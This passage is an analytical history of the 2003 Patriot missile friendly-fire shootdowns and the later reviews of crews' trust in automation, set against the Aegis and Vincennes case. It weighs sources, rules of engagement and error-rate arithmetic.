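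The board suspected that the codes were missing partly because the battery was isolated. Its communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, which had proper voice and data links. The crew therefore lacked the wider picture of friendly traffic that might have identified the track as a returning aircraft. The Defense Science Board found the same weakness elsewhere, writing that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with a link to its battalion headquarters that was sometimes weak.

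The inquiry also criticised the crew's training. The Army taught Patriot operators to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew was fully trained, but its training focused on generic threats and covered little about the particular weapons Iraq had or how to recognise a false alarm. A short delay would probably have prevented the shootdown by giving the software time to reclassify the Tornado as its flight path changed.

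The rules of engagement didn't provide much of a check either. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, notes that the battery was under a "weapons tight" order, which normally limits crews to targets they have positively identified as hostile. The order didn't protect the Tornado because the crew could still fire in self-defence, and the software's label was enough to justify doing so. The British board concluded that the rules were not robust enough to prevent a friendly aircraft from being shot down in this way.

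Planners could have kept the aircraft away from the Patriot batteries. The pilot followed the published speeds and altitudes for returning to Ali Al Salem, but those procedures did not account for where the batteries were or where their missiles could reach. The Defense Science Board later called for safe return corridors.

The board did not rank these factors, but its wording implies a rough order. It was sure that a working Mode IV would have prevented the shootdown. It thought that a delay in firing would probably have prevented it too, and that better communications would have made the right identification more likely. Mode IV depended on the British aircraft, and the other two factors depended on the American battery.

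The US and British governments emphasized different causes. In the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), officials at Central Command, the US headquarters for the war, traced the misidentification to the failed transponder. They found no negligence by the crew, and nobody was disciplined. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament on the same day that the immediate cause was that the battery mistook the aircraft for a hostile missile, and that the transponder was one of several contributory factors. Both statements fit the evidence, but the American one doesn't mention that a missing transponder reply should have proved little about whether the aircraft was hostile.

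On the British side, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a change to the Tornado so that its cockpit warning would work in all types of failure.

### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

The day after the Tornado was shot down, the radar of a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a HARM, a missile that homes in on radar signals, and damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery, an unnamed defence official explained in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003).

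Sources disagree about the date, but 24 March is much better supported than 25 March. According to Fox News, Central Command announced the incident on Tuesday 25 March and said that it had happened on Monday, the 24th. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* also gives the 24th. A later Fox News report gives the 25th, probably because its writer mistook the day of the announcement for the day of the attack.

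It is less clear whether the battery was about to fire. The Los Angeles Times wrote that it was preparing to fire and that the pilot averted disaster by shooting first, but a radar lock shows only that a radar is following an aircraft closely. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) gives a more alarming account, in which the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. StrategyPage gave no source for this, so it deserves little weight.

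The pilot's motives are in dispute too. The Defense Science Board wrote that he believed the battery was an enemy missile system. An article in the newsletter Trench Art, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, *The Unseen War*, reports that the Air Force called the attack an accident. But it also quotes an F-16 pilot who expressed little regret. He said that Patriot crews had been "locking us up on a regular basis" and that they now had one fewer radar to do it with.

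Lambeth found that many allied pilots considered Patriot a bigger danger than any of Iraq's surface-to-air missiles. When a Patriot radar locked on, some pilots released chaff (metal strips that confuse radar), manoeuvred hard and called the airborne control aircraft to get the battery to stop. These reactions were also risky, because diving or turning sharply to escape a radar may make an aircraft's path look less like a flight home.

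The F-16 incident also makes it a little easier to understand why the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado feared an anti-radiation missile. One did hit a Patriot radar that week, although an American had fired it.

### Launchers on standby

A Central Command spokesman said on 25 March that investigators were looking for "procedural changes" to protect aircrews and Patriot crews. FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* reported that the command regarded the Tornado and F-16 incidents as separate.

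According to Hawley, after the Tornado shootdown commanders had fire units put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. He does not name the officer who made the decision or give its date, which can only be placed between 23 March and 2 April. He writes that commanders "apparently" wanted a second look before the system could engage.

A launch needs a decision to engage and a launcher that is ready to fire. In automatic mode, the software makes the decision. Putting the launchers on standby prevents a launch, but the software can still decide to engage. As soon as one launcher returns to ready, the system fires at a qualifying track unless somebody stops it.

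| Setting | Who decides to engage | What a person must do for a missile to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic, launchers ready | An operator | Authorise a shot at a particular track |
| Automatic, launchers ready | The software | Nothing |
| Automatic, launchers on standby | The software | Bring a launcher to ready |

In principle, standby gives people the same protection as semi-automatic mode because both require a person to act before the system fires, but the acts differ. An operator who authorises a shot knows that he is firing at something. Bringing a launcher to ready sounds like preparation, and in semi-automatic mode it is only that. Under the standby order, the same step could launch a missile, but its name had not changed.

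Commanders could have switched the batteries to semi-automatic mode instead, but Hawley thinks this mode gives a crew too little help against ballistic missiles. With launchers on standby, the software could keep preparing the interception while someone checked the target again, which left less to do if the threat was real. The compromise was sensible as long as everyone in the chain remembered what "ready" now meant.

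The second look also required new information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the software's label for the track, no transponder reply and no picture of the surrounding traffic. A pause would have given the software time to reclassify a descending aircraft, but if the label stayed the same, the person deciding whether to fire needed better information from elsewhere, most obviously from battalion headquarters.

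Hawley is the source for the standby order. Breaking Defense repeats his version and adds no evidence. Trench Art partly supports it, reporting that commanders barred crews from putting launchers on fully automatic. But it mentions this ban after the F/A-18's loss and gives no date, and the order Hawley describes left the system in automatic with its launchers on standby. Trench Art may be describing a later order or simplifying the one Hawley describes.

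### False missiles on the screen

According to Hawley, the second shootdown began with a false ballistic missile track. The Army later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar.

A radar measures distance by timing an echo. Its pulse travels at the speed of light, *c*, so an echo that returns after *t* seconds comes from an object *ct*/2 away. If the radar mistakes a pulse from another transmitter for an echo, it calculates a distance to an object that isn't there. If that stray pulse arrives ten millionths of a second sooner each second, relative to the radar's own pulse, the false object appears to approach at 1.5 kilometres a second, about the speed of a short-range ballistic missile. Radars have filters against such pulses, and this example shows only how interference can look like a fast target. Hawley does not say where the interference came from.

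In a Register article reprinted by the AI Incident Database, a journalist named Riggs recalled seeing operators watch "spurious targets" that Patriot had identified as incoming ballistic missiles. Some of these targets corresponded to no physical object, and others were American aircraft. He was once in a command post where everyone was staring at the screens when a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. His account is good evidence that false ballistic tracks were a wider problem in 2003, but it doesn't show what caused the one on 2 April.

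### How the order to get ready destroyed an F/A-18

On the night of 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White flew an F/A-18C from the carrier USS Kitty Hawk to support the Army's 3rd Infantry Division, according to the military news site SOFREP. He and another F/A-18 pilot were near Karbala, on their way back to the ship, when the batteries reported a missile.

Central Command released a summary of its investigation more than 20 months later, and The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes it. The first two steps below come from that summary, and the next three from Hawley alone.

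1. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the Information Coordination Central, the battalion's command post, which also designated the track a missile.
2. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front reported a missile too. Its crew decided that the battery and the unit it was protecting were the target.
3. The tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement at the command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare.
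4. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The first available launcher became ready and fired.
5. The PAC-3 interceptor's seeker had no missile to find, but it found White's aircraft.

White noticed the missile and tried to dodge it, according to Trench Art, but it destroyed his aircraft and killed him. The other pilot survived.

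The full sequence makes sense, but it joins together two accounts that do not agree on everything.

| | Central Command's summary, in The Washington Post | Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| What was on the screen | The F/A-18, which the crews mistook for a missile | A false track, with the F/A-18 nearby by chance |
| What the command post ordered | The launch of two missiles | Launchers to ready |
| What happened to those responsible | No disciplinary action | An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director |

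An Army board had recommended a reprimand, and Central Command could have decided against it, which would resolve the disagreement about discipline. The board faulted the director for not ending the engagement after launch, when it believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want the soldiers punished either.

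The disagreement about the order matters far more. If the command post knowingly ordered two launches, the standby measure worked in the narrow sense that people took a second look before firing, although they made the same mistake as the software. The fault would then lie in the classification and in the confidence the two batteries gave each other. If the director meant the order only as an instruction to get ready, the safety measure itself caused a launch that nobody had decided on.

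Both versions may describe the same order. An order to bring launchers to ready had the effect of an order to fire, and an official writing a short public summary might have recorded it that way. Hawley spoke to the senior officer who ran the Army's inquiry, so he was well placed to learn the details. His version also explains why a measure designed to slow Patriot down failed to do so. But he published it almost 14 years afterwards, and the summary mentions a specific number of missiles, which fits poorly with an order only to prepare.

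Hawley's explanation of the track depends on an unlikely coincidence. A missile seeker searches only a small part of the sky at the end of its flight, so the track of a nonexistent missile would have had to lead the interceptor close to a real aircraft. With so many aircraft in the air, that could have happened. In Central Command's version, the radars were tracking the F/A-18 all along, which requires no coincidence, but the summary doesn't explain how the crews mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. Interference that distorted the F/A-18's track would fit parts of both accounts, but this is a guess, and the evidence to test it may not exist. The Defense Science Board was still hearing a new assessment of the incident in March 2004 and wrote that there was often too little data to determine exact causes.

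In either version, the second battery's report matched the first, and Central Command found that the matching reports left everyone "increasingly confident". If each battery had one chance in a thousand of making such an error, and the errors were independent, both would make it together only once in a million cases. But the two batteries used the same kind of radar and the same classification rules. If one cause could fool both, their agreement was little better evidence than a single report. The director took it as confirmation that there was a missile, when it showed only that two radars had produced a missile track.

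### The Air Force takes away Patriot's authority to fire

Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, the commander of coalition air forces, spoke to reporters on 5 April. He said that his command had taken every measure to avoid such losses, but that battlefield conditions sometimes made it impossible to eliminate them (Burnham, *Friendly fire incidents will be investigated*).

According to Hawley, the Air Force then went much further than the standby order and barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless the responsible Air Force controller specifically approved it.

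The main change was the removal of the self-defence exception. The Air Force already had tactical control of air defence on the night the Tornado was lost, but a battery could fire on its own judgement if it believed an anti-radiation missile was coming at it. That exception had allowed an isolated crew to shoot down a British aircraft without breaking a rule. Removing it closed the gap, but also meant that a crew under real attack would have to ask permission to defend itself.

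Evidence from other sources fits Hawley's account but doesn't prove it. In December 2004, the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* described new satellite radios that connected battalion command posts to a higher headquarters, which it called the "Identification and Engagement Authority". The Army was evidently planning for someone above the battalion to approve shots. But the statement doesn't mention a wartime order, and the Army might have wanted the radios anyway. On 21 April 2003, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, was still calling for tighter rules of engagement in a Los Angeles Times piece, apparently unaware that the Air Force had already imposed about the tightest rule possible.

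Trench Art lists milder safety measures. Besides the ban on fully automatic launchers, it mentions that pilots were told to use unencrypted IFF because it was more reliable. That would have helped where the Mode IV equipment was at fault, provided the batteries now had the codes.

### How close this came to a stand-down

The decision did not formally remove Patriot from combat, although Hawley writes that it "took Patriot out of the fight". The batteries stayed in place with their radars on, their crews at work and their missiles loaded, and they could still fire with permission. Whether permission could have arrived in time depended on the incoming weapon.

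Getting an answer in time would have been hardest with the missiles Iraq had. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* lists Ababil-100 and al Samoud missiles, FROG rockets and one cruise missile, but no Scuds. United Nations resolutions had limited Iraq's ballistic missiles to a range of 150 kilometres. Simple ballistic formulas give a missile with that range a flight time of just under three minutes and an arrival speed of about 1.2 kilometres a second, so it covers its last 50 kilometres in roughly 40 seconds. A request from the battery has to pass through the battalion to the Air Force controller, and the answer has to return the same way. If each of those four messages takes ten seconds, they use up the 40 seconds and leave the controller no time to think.

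A battery that detected the missile earlier would have had more time, and controllers with good warning of a launch could have approved shots in advance. But the coalition also feared chemical warheads and wanted to intercept missiles high up, which meant firing sooner. The new rule also depended on communications. The Tornado battery had reached its headquarters only through a neighbour's radio. Requiring such a battery to get permission for every shot would have been close to ordering it to stand down.

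Hawley reports that there were no more Patriot launches during the invasion and that "luckily" there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. Any harm from the restriction is therefore hypothetical. Before it took effect, Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi missiles in about two weeks. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and found that the attacking missiles had caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. According to Central Command, another six missiles had been heading for places that Patriot crews did not need to defend.

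If Iraq had kept firing at the same rate for another two weeks, and permission to engage had come too late half the time, four or five missiles would have reached areas that Patriot was supposed to protect. They might have killed no one if they had landed in the desert, but a single hit on a crowded camp could have killed far more people than the two shootdowns did. Both the rate of fire and the share of late permissions are assumptions. Iraq might have fired less often, because American troops were closing in on Baghdad and it was losing territory and the means to launch.

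The restriction was probably a reasonable risk in early April 2003, but it would have been a poor one in the war's first week. It gave up protection against Iraqi missiles, a shrinking threat, to prevent more mistaken shootdowns by Patriot, which had just killed a third airman. It did not weaken defence against enemy aircraft, since Iraqi jets never attacked and Patriot had no role in that defence. But Hawley is right to speak of luck, because neither the Army nor the Air Force could be sure that Iraq had fired its last missile.

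In January 2017, Hawley wrote that "similar" restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force retained engagement authority for any Patriot shot. The restrictions may have changed somewhat by then, and he does not say whether batteries had regained the right to fire in self-defence. An Air Force general's headquarters had also controlled air defence before the shootdowns, so part of what he describes may simply be the normal division of labour between the two services. If the ban on self-defence also survived, Patriot crews had spent nearly 14 years under a rule that the Air Force made for the last days of the invasion.

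## What the Patriot reviews found about trust in automation

Commanders restricted Patriot within days of each shootdown, but the military took longer to explain why its crews had believed what their screens showed. Three American reviews examined this question: an Army board of inquiry, a Defense Science Board task force, and an Army Research Laboratory project called Patriot Vigilance. All three found that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software and recommended changing the training.

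The laboratory's researchers read the board's documents, and the task force heard briefings on the Army's and the Air Force's investigations. Because the reviews worked from many of the same facts, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been independent.

| Review | Main evidence | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Army board of inquiry | Its own investigation of the shootdowns | Phrases that Hawley quotes from classified reports |
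| Defense Science Board task force, August 2003 to June 2004 | Briefings from the services, Patriot's manufacturer and others | A short summary dated January 2005 |
| Patriot Vigilance, from 2004 | Board documents, interviews and observation of training | Several technical reports |

### The Army board of inquiry

The Army was criticising its own training within months of the invasion. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported on an Army lessons-learned briefing, which said Patriot's control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper dated 19 September, also listed training among the problems that might have contributed to friendly fire.

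The briefing advised commanders to make every effort "to avoid autonomous fire units", which Government Executive took as advice to run Patriot manually. But in air defence, an autonomous unit can also mean one that has lost contact with its headquarters and fights on its own judgement. That meaning fits the poorly connected battery that shot down the Tornado, so the advice may have been more about maintaining radio contact than about avoiding automatic mode.

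The board of inquiry was much blunter. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, quotes it as calling Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for considering soldiers' abilities when developing equipment.) According to the board, Patriot training emphasised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". Hawley says several other phrases he quotes without a citation, including "fascination with and blind faith in technology", also come from the classified reports.

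Hawley probably took his description of Patriot's culture from the same reports: "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss described the training in almost the same words, but did not include "without question". The British and American investigators shared information, so one group may have borrowed the phrase from the other.

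These quotations give the board's conclusions but not how many crews it interviewed, or whether it compared the crews that fired on friendly aircraft with others that saw false missiles and held their fire. Hawley also chose the quotations, and he agreed with the board on most points. He disagreed with its recommendation to reprimand the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. A badly trained officer can still overlook something he should have noticed, but the more the board blamed the training, the harder it became to justify punishing him.

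### The Defense Science Board task force

Michael Williams, a retired Marine general, and William Delaney of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory led the task force. Its main question was whether the Army could build the lessons of 2003 into Patriot and its planned successor, MEADS, so it spent much of its time on equipment and development plans.

An official from the Army's missile-defence program office, who was also the task force's government adviser, gave five of the seven briefings at the first meeting. At later meetings, the task force heard from Raytheon, Central Command, the Army's inspector general and the Air Force's friendly-fire investigators. One briefing covered training for the move to MEADS, but none of the listed titles mentions how operators judge a computer's output. The summary states that the crews were "trained to trust the system's software" but does not give the evidence for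 this.

The task force argued that Patriot would need to operate largely automatically against heavy missile attacks, but that this "seemed to be a poor match" for a war with nine missile engagements and 41,000 friendly sorties. It did not call the crews biased. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. SpaceNews fairly summarized this as a finding that Patriot had too much autonomy, but left out the need for automation against heavy attacks.

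The first failure on the task force's list was Mode IV IFF, not trust in automation. Mode IV had already performed badly in many training exercises, and the members were "puzzled" that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly. If Mode IV had worked reliably, the crews' trust in the software would have been much less dangerous.

Hawley quotes two unclassified passages from the full report, in which the task force recommends moving Patriot towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and training crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The task force finished its work in June 2004, four months before Hawley's laboratory presented its findings, although Hawley presents the report as reinforcing the laboratory's conclusions. The two groups did reach similar recommendations separately.

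### How Patriot Vigilance explained the crews' trust

The laboratory's project began with an email from Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, the Army's air-defence centre in Texas. He asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Vane had read the boards' conclusions and already suspected that operators had an "absolute trust in automation". He wanted to know how air defence had reached the point where the shootdowns were almost inevitable, rather than have them reconstructed again.

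Hawley and his colleagues spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the board's documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train. They developed a causal model in which five conditions together led crews to rely on the automation when they shouldn't have.

The problem starts with what the team called undisciplined automation, in which designers automated tasks without considering the effect on the people who would use the system. Operators were expected to handle whatever the computer couldn't, but the designers paid little attention to what those leftover tasks were, whether a person could do them, how to train for them, or how reliable the crew and computer would be together.

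In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) explain why the tasks that automation leaves to operators often make a bad job. There may be too many tasks or too few. Even highly motivated people struggle to keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. The tasks may also have no clear connection to one another. An operator who handles only disconnected parts of a process has trouble forming a mental model of it, and without one he can't easily tell when the computer has gone wrong.

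The second condition was that the Army knew from operational tests that Patriot misclassified tracks, but didn't deal with the problem. Software upgrades did not fully correct the errors, and the crews' training and procedures did not include warnings about them. Developers pursued technical remedies, including more artificial intelligence, and assumed that operators would catch the remaining errors, although nobody had tested whether they could.

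This part of the model has the best support from outside the laboratory. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* cites a 1996 Pentagon report that found "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests in the early 1990s. The military also confirmed friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one exercise, Patriots fired simulated missiles that, if real, would have destroyed a formation of four F-16s. A Joint Forces Command spokesperson told Arms Control Today about mistaken engagements in March 2000 and April 2002, the second less than a year before the invasion.

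Hawley's own profession, human factors, had missed the danger too. He reviewed about 20 years of human-factors assessments of Patriot and found that the early ones dealt mostly with controls, displays and users' opinions. The later ones had barely changed, even though the system had become more automated. When tests exposed problems with crew performance, people commonly dismissed them as training matters to fix later, and then mostly didn't fix them. The assessments never mentioned the Vincennes, although human-factors researchers had written about it widely.

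The third condition was the culture of trust, which the Army's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 had strengthened. Users continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles. But the 1991 record was disputed. Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation of it, told CBS News that the best evidence supported between two and four interceptions out of 44. Even a perfect record against Scuds would have given crews very little evidence of how the software treated a Tornado coming in to land.

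The remaining two conditions concerned the crews. The Army taught them to fight an air battle much as it taught them to pack up and move a battery, as a routine to master. Crews who were good at the routines thought they were ready for combat, and their evaluations, which tested the same routines, reinforced that belief. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the battery's control station and the battalion command post, the two places where someone could most easily have stopped a bad shot. In 2017 Hawley added that the Army had reduced its crews' experience and training after 1991.

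According to the model, these conditions produced automation bias, and Hawley warned against putting too much of the blame for it on the operators.

The model is a plausible account of what happened, but Hawley's team built it to explain two known failures and did not test it against cases that ended well, of which there were probably many. CBS News quotes an Army report that "various Patriot locations throughout the theater" were seeing ballistic missiles that didn't exist. The computers usually corrected these errors themselves, but not always. Riggs, the journalist who saw such targets on one battery's screens, said its operators wondered whether they were a figment of the computer's imagination, so those operators did not trust the system absolutely. If crews held fire on many false missiles because they doubted them, the model needs to explain why two other crews fired.

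The British Ministry of Defence estimated that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds. They may have counted from different moments. In a minute, a crew might question the software's label or call a neighbouring battery, but in ten seconds it can do little more than accept or reject what is on the screen.

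Some contrary evidence was available in principle. Anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, and CBS News reports that no Iraqi aircraft were flying on the third day of the war. A crew that habitually asked where a missile had come from might have hesitated, but only if it knew that no Iraqi jets were flying. This battery had poor communications and couldn't be sure that none would appear.

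The evidence of too much trust in automation is therefore stronger against the Army as an institution than against either crew. The Army had test results showing that Patriot misclassified tracks, but it trained soldiers as if the system didn't. It is much harder to show that the crews ignored something they knew.

### The warning of 1992

Hawley says he foresaw the problem in 1992, when he was working on automated command and control for the air-defence community at Fort Bliss. The research he read convinced him that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode, as it had against the Scuds. He urged the people developing the system and its training to be cautious, but "got nowhere", and he set out his case in an unpublished paper.

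After the shootdowns he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A warrant officer on the investigating team later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

That high praise is difficult to check. The paper that Hawley, Mares and Giammanco published in 2005 has the same title, but it is an updated version. It discusses the 2003 shootdowns and cites research from as late as 2004, so it can't show what Hawley wrote in 1992.

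Hawley's *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (1994) is better evidence because it describes work done between October 1992 and September 1993, before the 2003 shootdowns. He cites Patriot as a system whose operators had become supervisors of a computer. He warns that badly designed automation could lead to "catastrophic system failure" because operators lose track of the situation and their skills decay.

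These are the weaknesses the reviews described a decade later. Still, the report's statement of the problem does not mention friendly aircraft, misclassified tracks or the dangers of Patriot's automatic mode. It also accepts that ballistic missiles leave crews too little time to manage without computers. The report supports Hawley's claim that he warned the Army about what automation would do to its crews, but not the warrant officer's claim that Hawley predicted everything. The warning is so general that it would apply almost as well to a nuclear power station or an airliner's cockpit. Hawley says that his field is good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make but very weak at predicting when or how often.

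It isn't clear how many people saw the warning, either. According to a notice in the 1994 report, its only primary distribution was to the Defense Technical Information Center, an archive. People who never read the report can't fairly be accused of ignoring it. The failed tests and exercises are more serious for the Army, because its own units took part in them and the error was the same one that later killed three airmen.

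### What an error rate of 18% means

Vane asked for the laboratory's help because of what Hawley calls an unacceptable rate of fratricide. American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in 2003, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) gives the same figures.

This percentage depends as much on how many missiles Iraq fired as on how often Patriot made mistakes. Suppose there are *F* friendly sorties, each with a chance *p* of being fired on by mistake, and Patriot engages *M* enemy missiles. The expected number of mistaken shots is *pF*, and their share of all engagements is roughly *pF*/(*pF* + *M*). In 2003 there were two mistaken shots in about 41,000 sorties, so *p* was about one in 20,500. The table keeps *p* and *F* constant and changes only *M*.

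| Missiles engaged | Mistaken shots | Total engagements | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 11 | 18% |
| 90 | 2 | 92 | 2.2% |
| 900 | 2 | 902 | 0.2% |

Against 900 missiles, Patriot would have seemed right 99.8% of the time while shooting down just as many friendly aircraft. What matters to a pilot is the risk per sortie, which is the same in every row. An operator about to fire needs the last column. About one engagement in five or six was against a friendly aircraft in the actual war, compared with about one in 450 in the hypothetical one. Trust that would be sensible in a huge raid was therefore dangerous in Iraq, even with the same software and crews.

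The calculation assumes that every sortie was equally exposed, although many never went near a Patriot battery. It counts one engagement per incoming missile, however many interceptors the crew fires. It also assumes that a heavy raid would not change the risk to each aircraft. In practice, commanders might keep aircraft out of the area, which would reduce mistakes, but frightened crews and debris in the sky might lead to more.

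Two shootdowns are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 18% figure is just as uncertain. If such errors happen independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for two in 41,000 sorties runs from about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700.

The nine missiles in the example are only the ones that Patriot engaged. According to the Arms Control Association, Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles. If Patriot had engaged all 23 and made the same two mistakes, 8% of its engagements would have been mistaken.

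The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot radars may have had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, given about 60 fire units and 41,000 flights. The total would have been about 2.5 million if every unit had seen every flight once. With that many observations, even a very rare failure could cause a shootdown, so a system that identifies aircraft correctly almost every time can still be too dangerous to trust without a check.

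Hawley, Mares and Giammanco cite research that recommends teaching operators how reliable their automation is and how that changes with the situation. For a Patriot crew, this would mean learning to trust a missile label less when many friendly aircraft are flying and few missiles are coming in.

CBS News counted 12 engagements, "three of them with our own planes", and *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), an online article based on the CBS programme, repeated the count. The third case is the F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar. The Defense Science Board also lists it as a fratricide incident, but the Patriot crew launched no missile. The total of 11, which excludes this case, is therefore the right one for judging how often crews fired at the wrong target. Including it raises the apparent error rate to 25%.

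### Did the Army favour the machine and the Navy the human?

The Patriot crews seem to have accepted wrong output from their computers, while the crew of the Vincennes seems to have overlooked correct output.

Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, attribute this difference to the Army organising Patriot around the system's decisions while the Navy organised Aegis around human ones. They note that the two systems have very similar automatic functions, so differences in how people use them must come largely from training, doctrine and staffing.

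The reviews make a good case about the Army for the years between the two wars with Iraq. They describe a culture of trust in automation and a reliance on drills, and the Army's 2002 manual made automatic engagement the default. They also attribute to the Defense Science Board the phrase "some human and some machine" and a "Swiss cheese" account of the shootdowns, in which gaps in several layers of protection line up. Neither appears in the board's public summary, although its description of "a complex chain of events and failures" is similar to the Swiss cheese account.

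But the Army came to prefer automatic mode only after Patriot began defending against ballistic missiles, so the preference may have had more to do with the type of target than with any lasting difference between soldiers and sailors.

The evidence about the Navy is thinner. Kahn and colleagues note that several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. They also rely on the 1991 Navy manual and its warning about IFF equipment. The manual came three years after the shootdown, so it can't show what the crew of the Vincennes had learned, and it may reflect what the Navy learned from the case. They quote another passage urging sailors to train "until actions become almost second nature", but that could just as easily describe the drills that the Army's board condemned.

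The behaviour of the Vincennes's crew doesn't fit a bias against machines very well. The identification supervisor probably accepted a misleading IFF display, which is much closer to what the Patriot crews did. The captain's adviser overlooked the correct altitude because he trusted his colleagues, and nothing suggests that he doubted the computer. The captain of the Sides kept his better judgement to himself because he trusted Aegis too much.

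Kahn and colleagues partly acknowledge this in a note that mentions later research on the Vincennes. That research pointed to display design and to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes.

The two systems also gave their crews very different jobs. Hawley describes a Patriot engagement as the work of "two people inside a van", often with seconds to decide about a possible missile. The Vincennes had a room full of specialists and nearly four minutes. A small crew with almost no time has to rely on its computer, while a large crew can more easily mislead itself by passing on bad reports. Researchers can't separate the effect of service culture from these differences with only one shootdown in 1988 and two in 2003. They would have to compare Army and Navy crews facing the same kind of threat with the same amount of time.

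The Army's own researchers saw a similarity where Kahn and colleagues see a contrast. The Navy had concluded from more than ten years of research after the Vincennes that good decisions depend on understanding the situation, which requires deep expertise and practice with ambiguous cases. Hawley and Mares (2007) reviewed these conclusions in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* and thought Patriot crews needed the same expertise and practice to avoid both "blind faith in the system" and "wholesale mistrust". That suggests the two services shared a weakness in how they prepared people to question what they were told, although more expert crews would help against either kind of mistake.

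## Why neither system was withdrawn

None of the published official reviews proposed retiring Aegis or Patriot. Admiral Crowe and the Defense Science Board discussed how to use and improve the systems, and both assumed that American forces would keep relying on them. They cited the threat from enemy missiles and the lack of a better defence. Outside analysts have inferred other reasons, chiefly that the Pentagon had committed too much money to stop, and that inquiries blaming the crews reduced the pressure to withdraw the equipment.

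Withdrawal could have meant a commander pulling a cruiser out of the Gulf or a battery out of Kuwait, or a service retiring the whole system. Crowe's best-known argument was only about pulling units out of a region.

### Crowe's argument for a cruiser in the Gulf

At the end of his endorsement of the Department of Defense's 1988 investigation, Crowe argued for keeping an Aegis cruiser in the Persian Gulf, a question Rear Admiral Fogarty had not examined. He wrote that the gravest danger to ships there was the Silkworm, a Chinese-made cruise missile that Iran could fire from its own coast. Iran's other weapons had to enter international waters or airspace before they could do harm, and American ships had more ways to counter them. A Silkworm on a prepared site could be fired at only a few minutes' notice, and its flight would last "a matter of seconds". The Aegis cruiser was the best American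 ship for stopping one, so Crowe strongly endorsed keeping a cruiser in the region for as long as the missile remained a likely threat.

A rough calculation supports his argument, though he understated the flight time a little. Because the earth curves, a ship's radar can't detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. The distance in kilometres is about 4.1 × (√*a* + √*b*), where *a* is the height of the radar and *b* the height of the missile, both in metres. For example, a radar 16 metres above the water would first detect a missile flying at 25 metres when it was about 37 kilometres away, though ducting can extend that range. At about 300 metres a second, the missile would arrive two minutes later. The long range of the Aegis radar is of little use against a missile like this, but its quick reaction could save the ship.

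The same endorsement also contains much of the case against sending the cruiser. Crowe wrote that operating close to an airfield on land could "severely" erode the advantages of Aegis, because the crew would lose the extra time that a long-range radar normally gives them. He attributed this to geography, not to a fault in the system. Before he finished his review, Time had reported that critics thought Aegis was better suited to the open ocean than to the crowded Gulf. But if geography was the problem, the Navy could have addressed it by choosing where to send the ship.

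Crowe could have replied that Iran's missile sites were on the coast too, so any ship protecting tankers had to work close to land. That would justify having a cruiser in the strait, but not using a missile-defence ship to chase speedboats towards an Iranian airport, as Rogers did.

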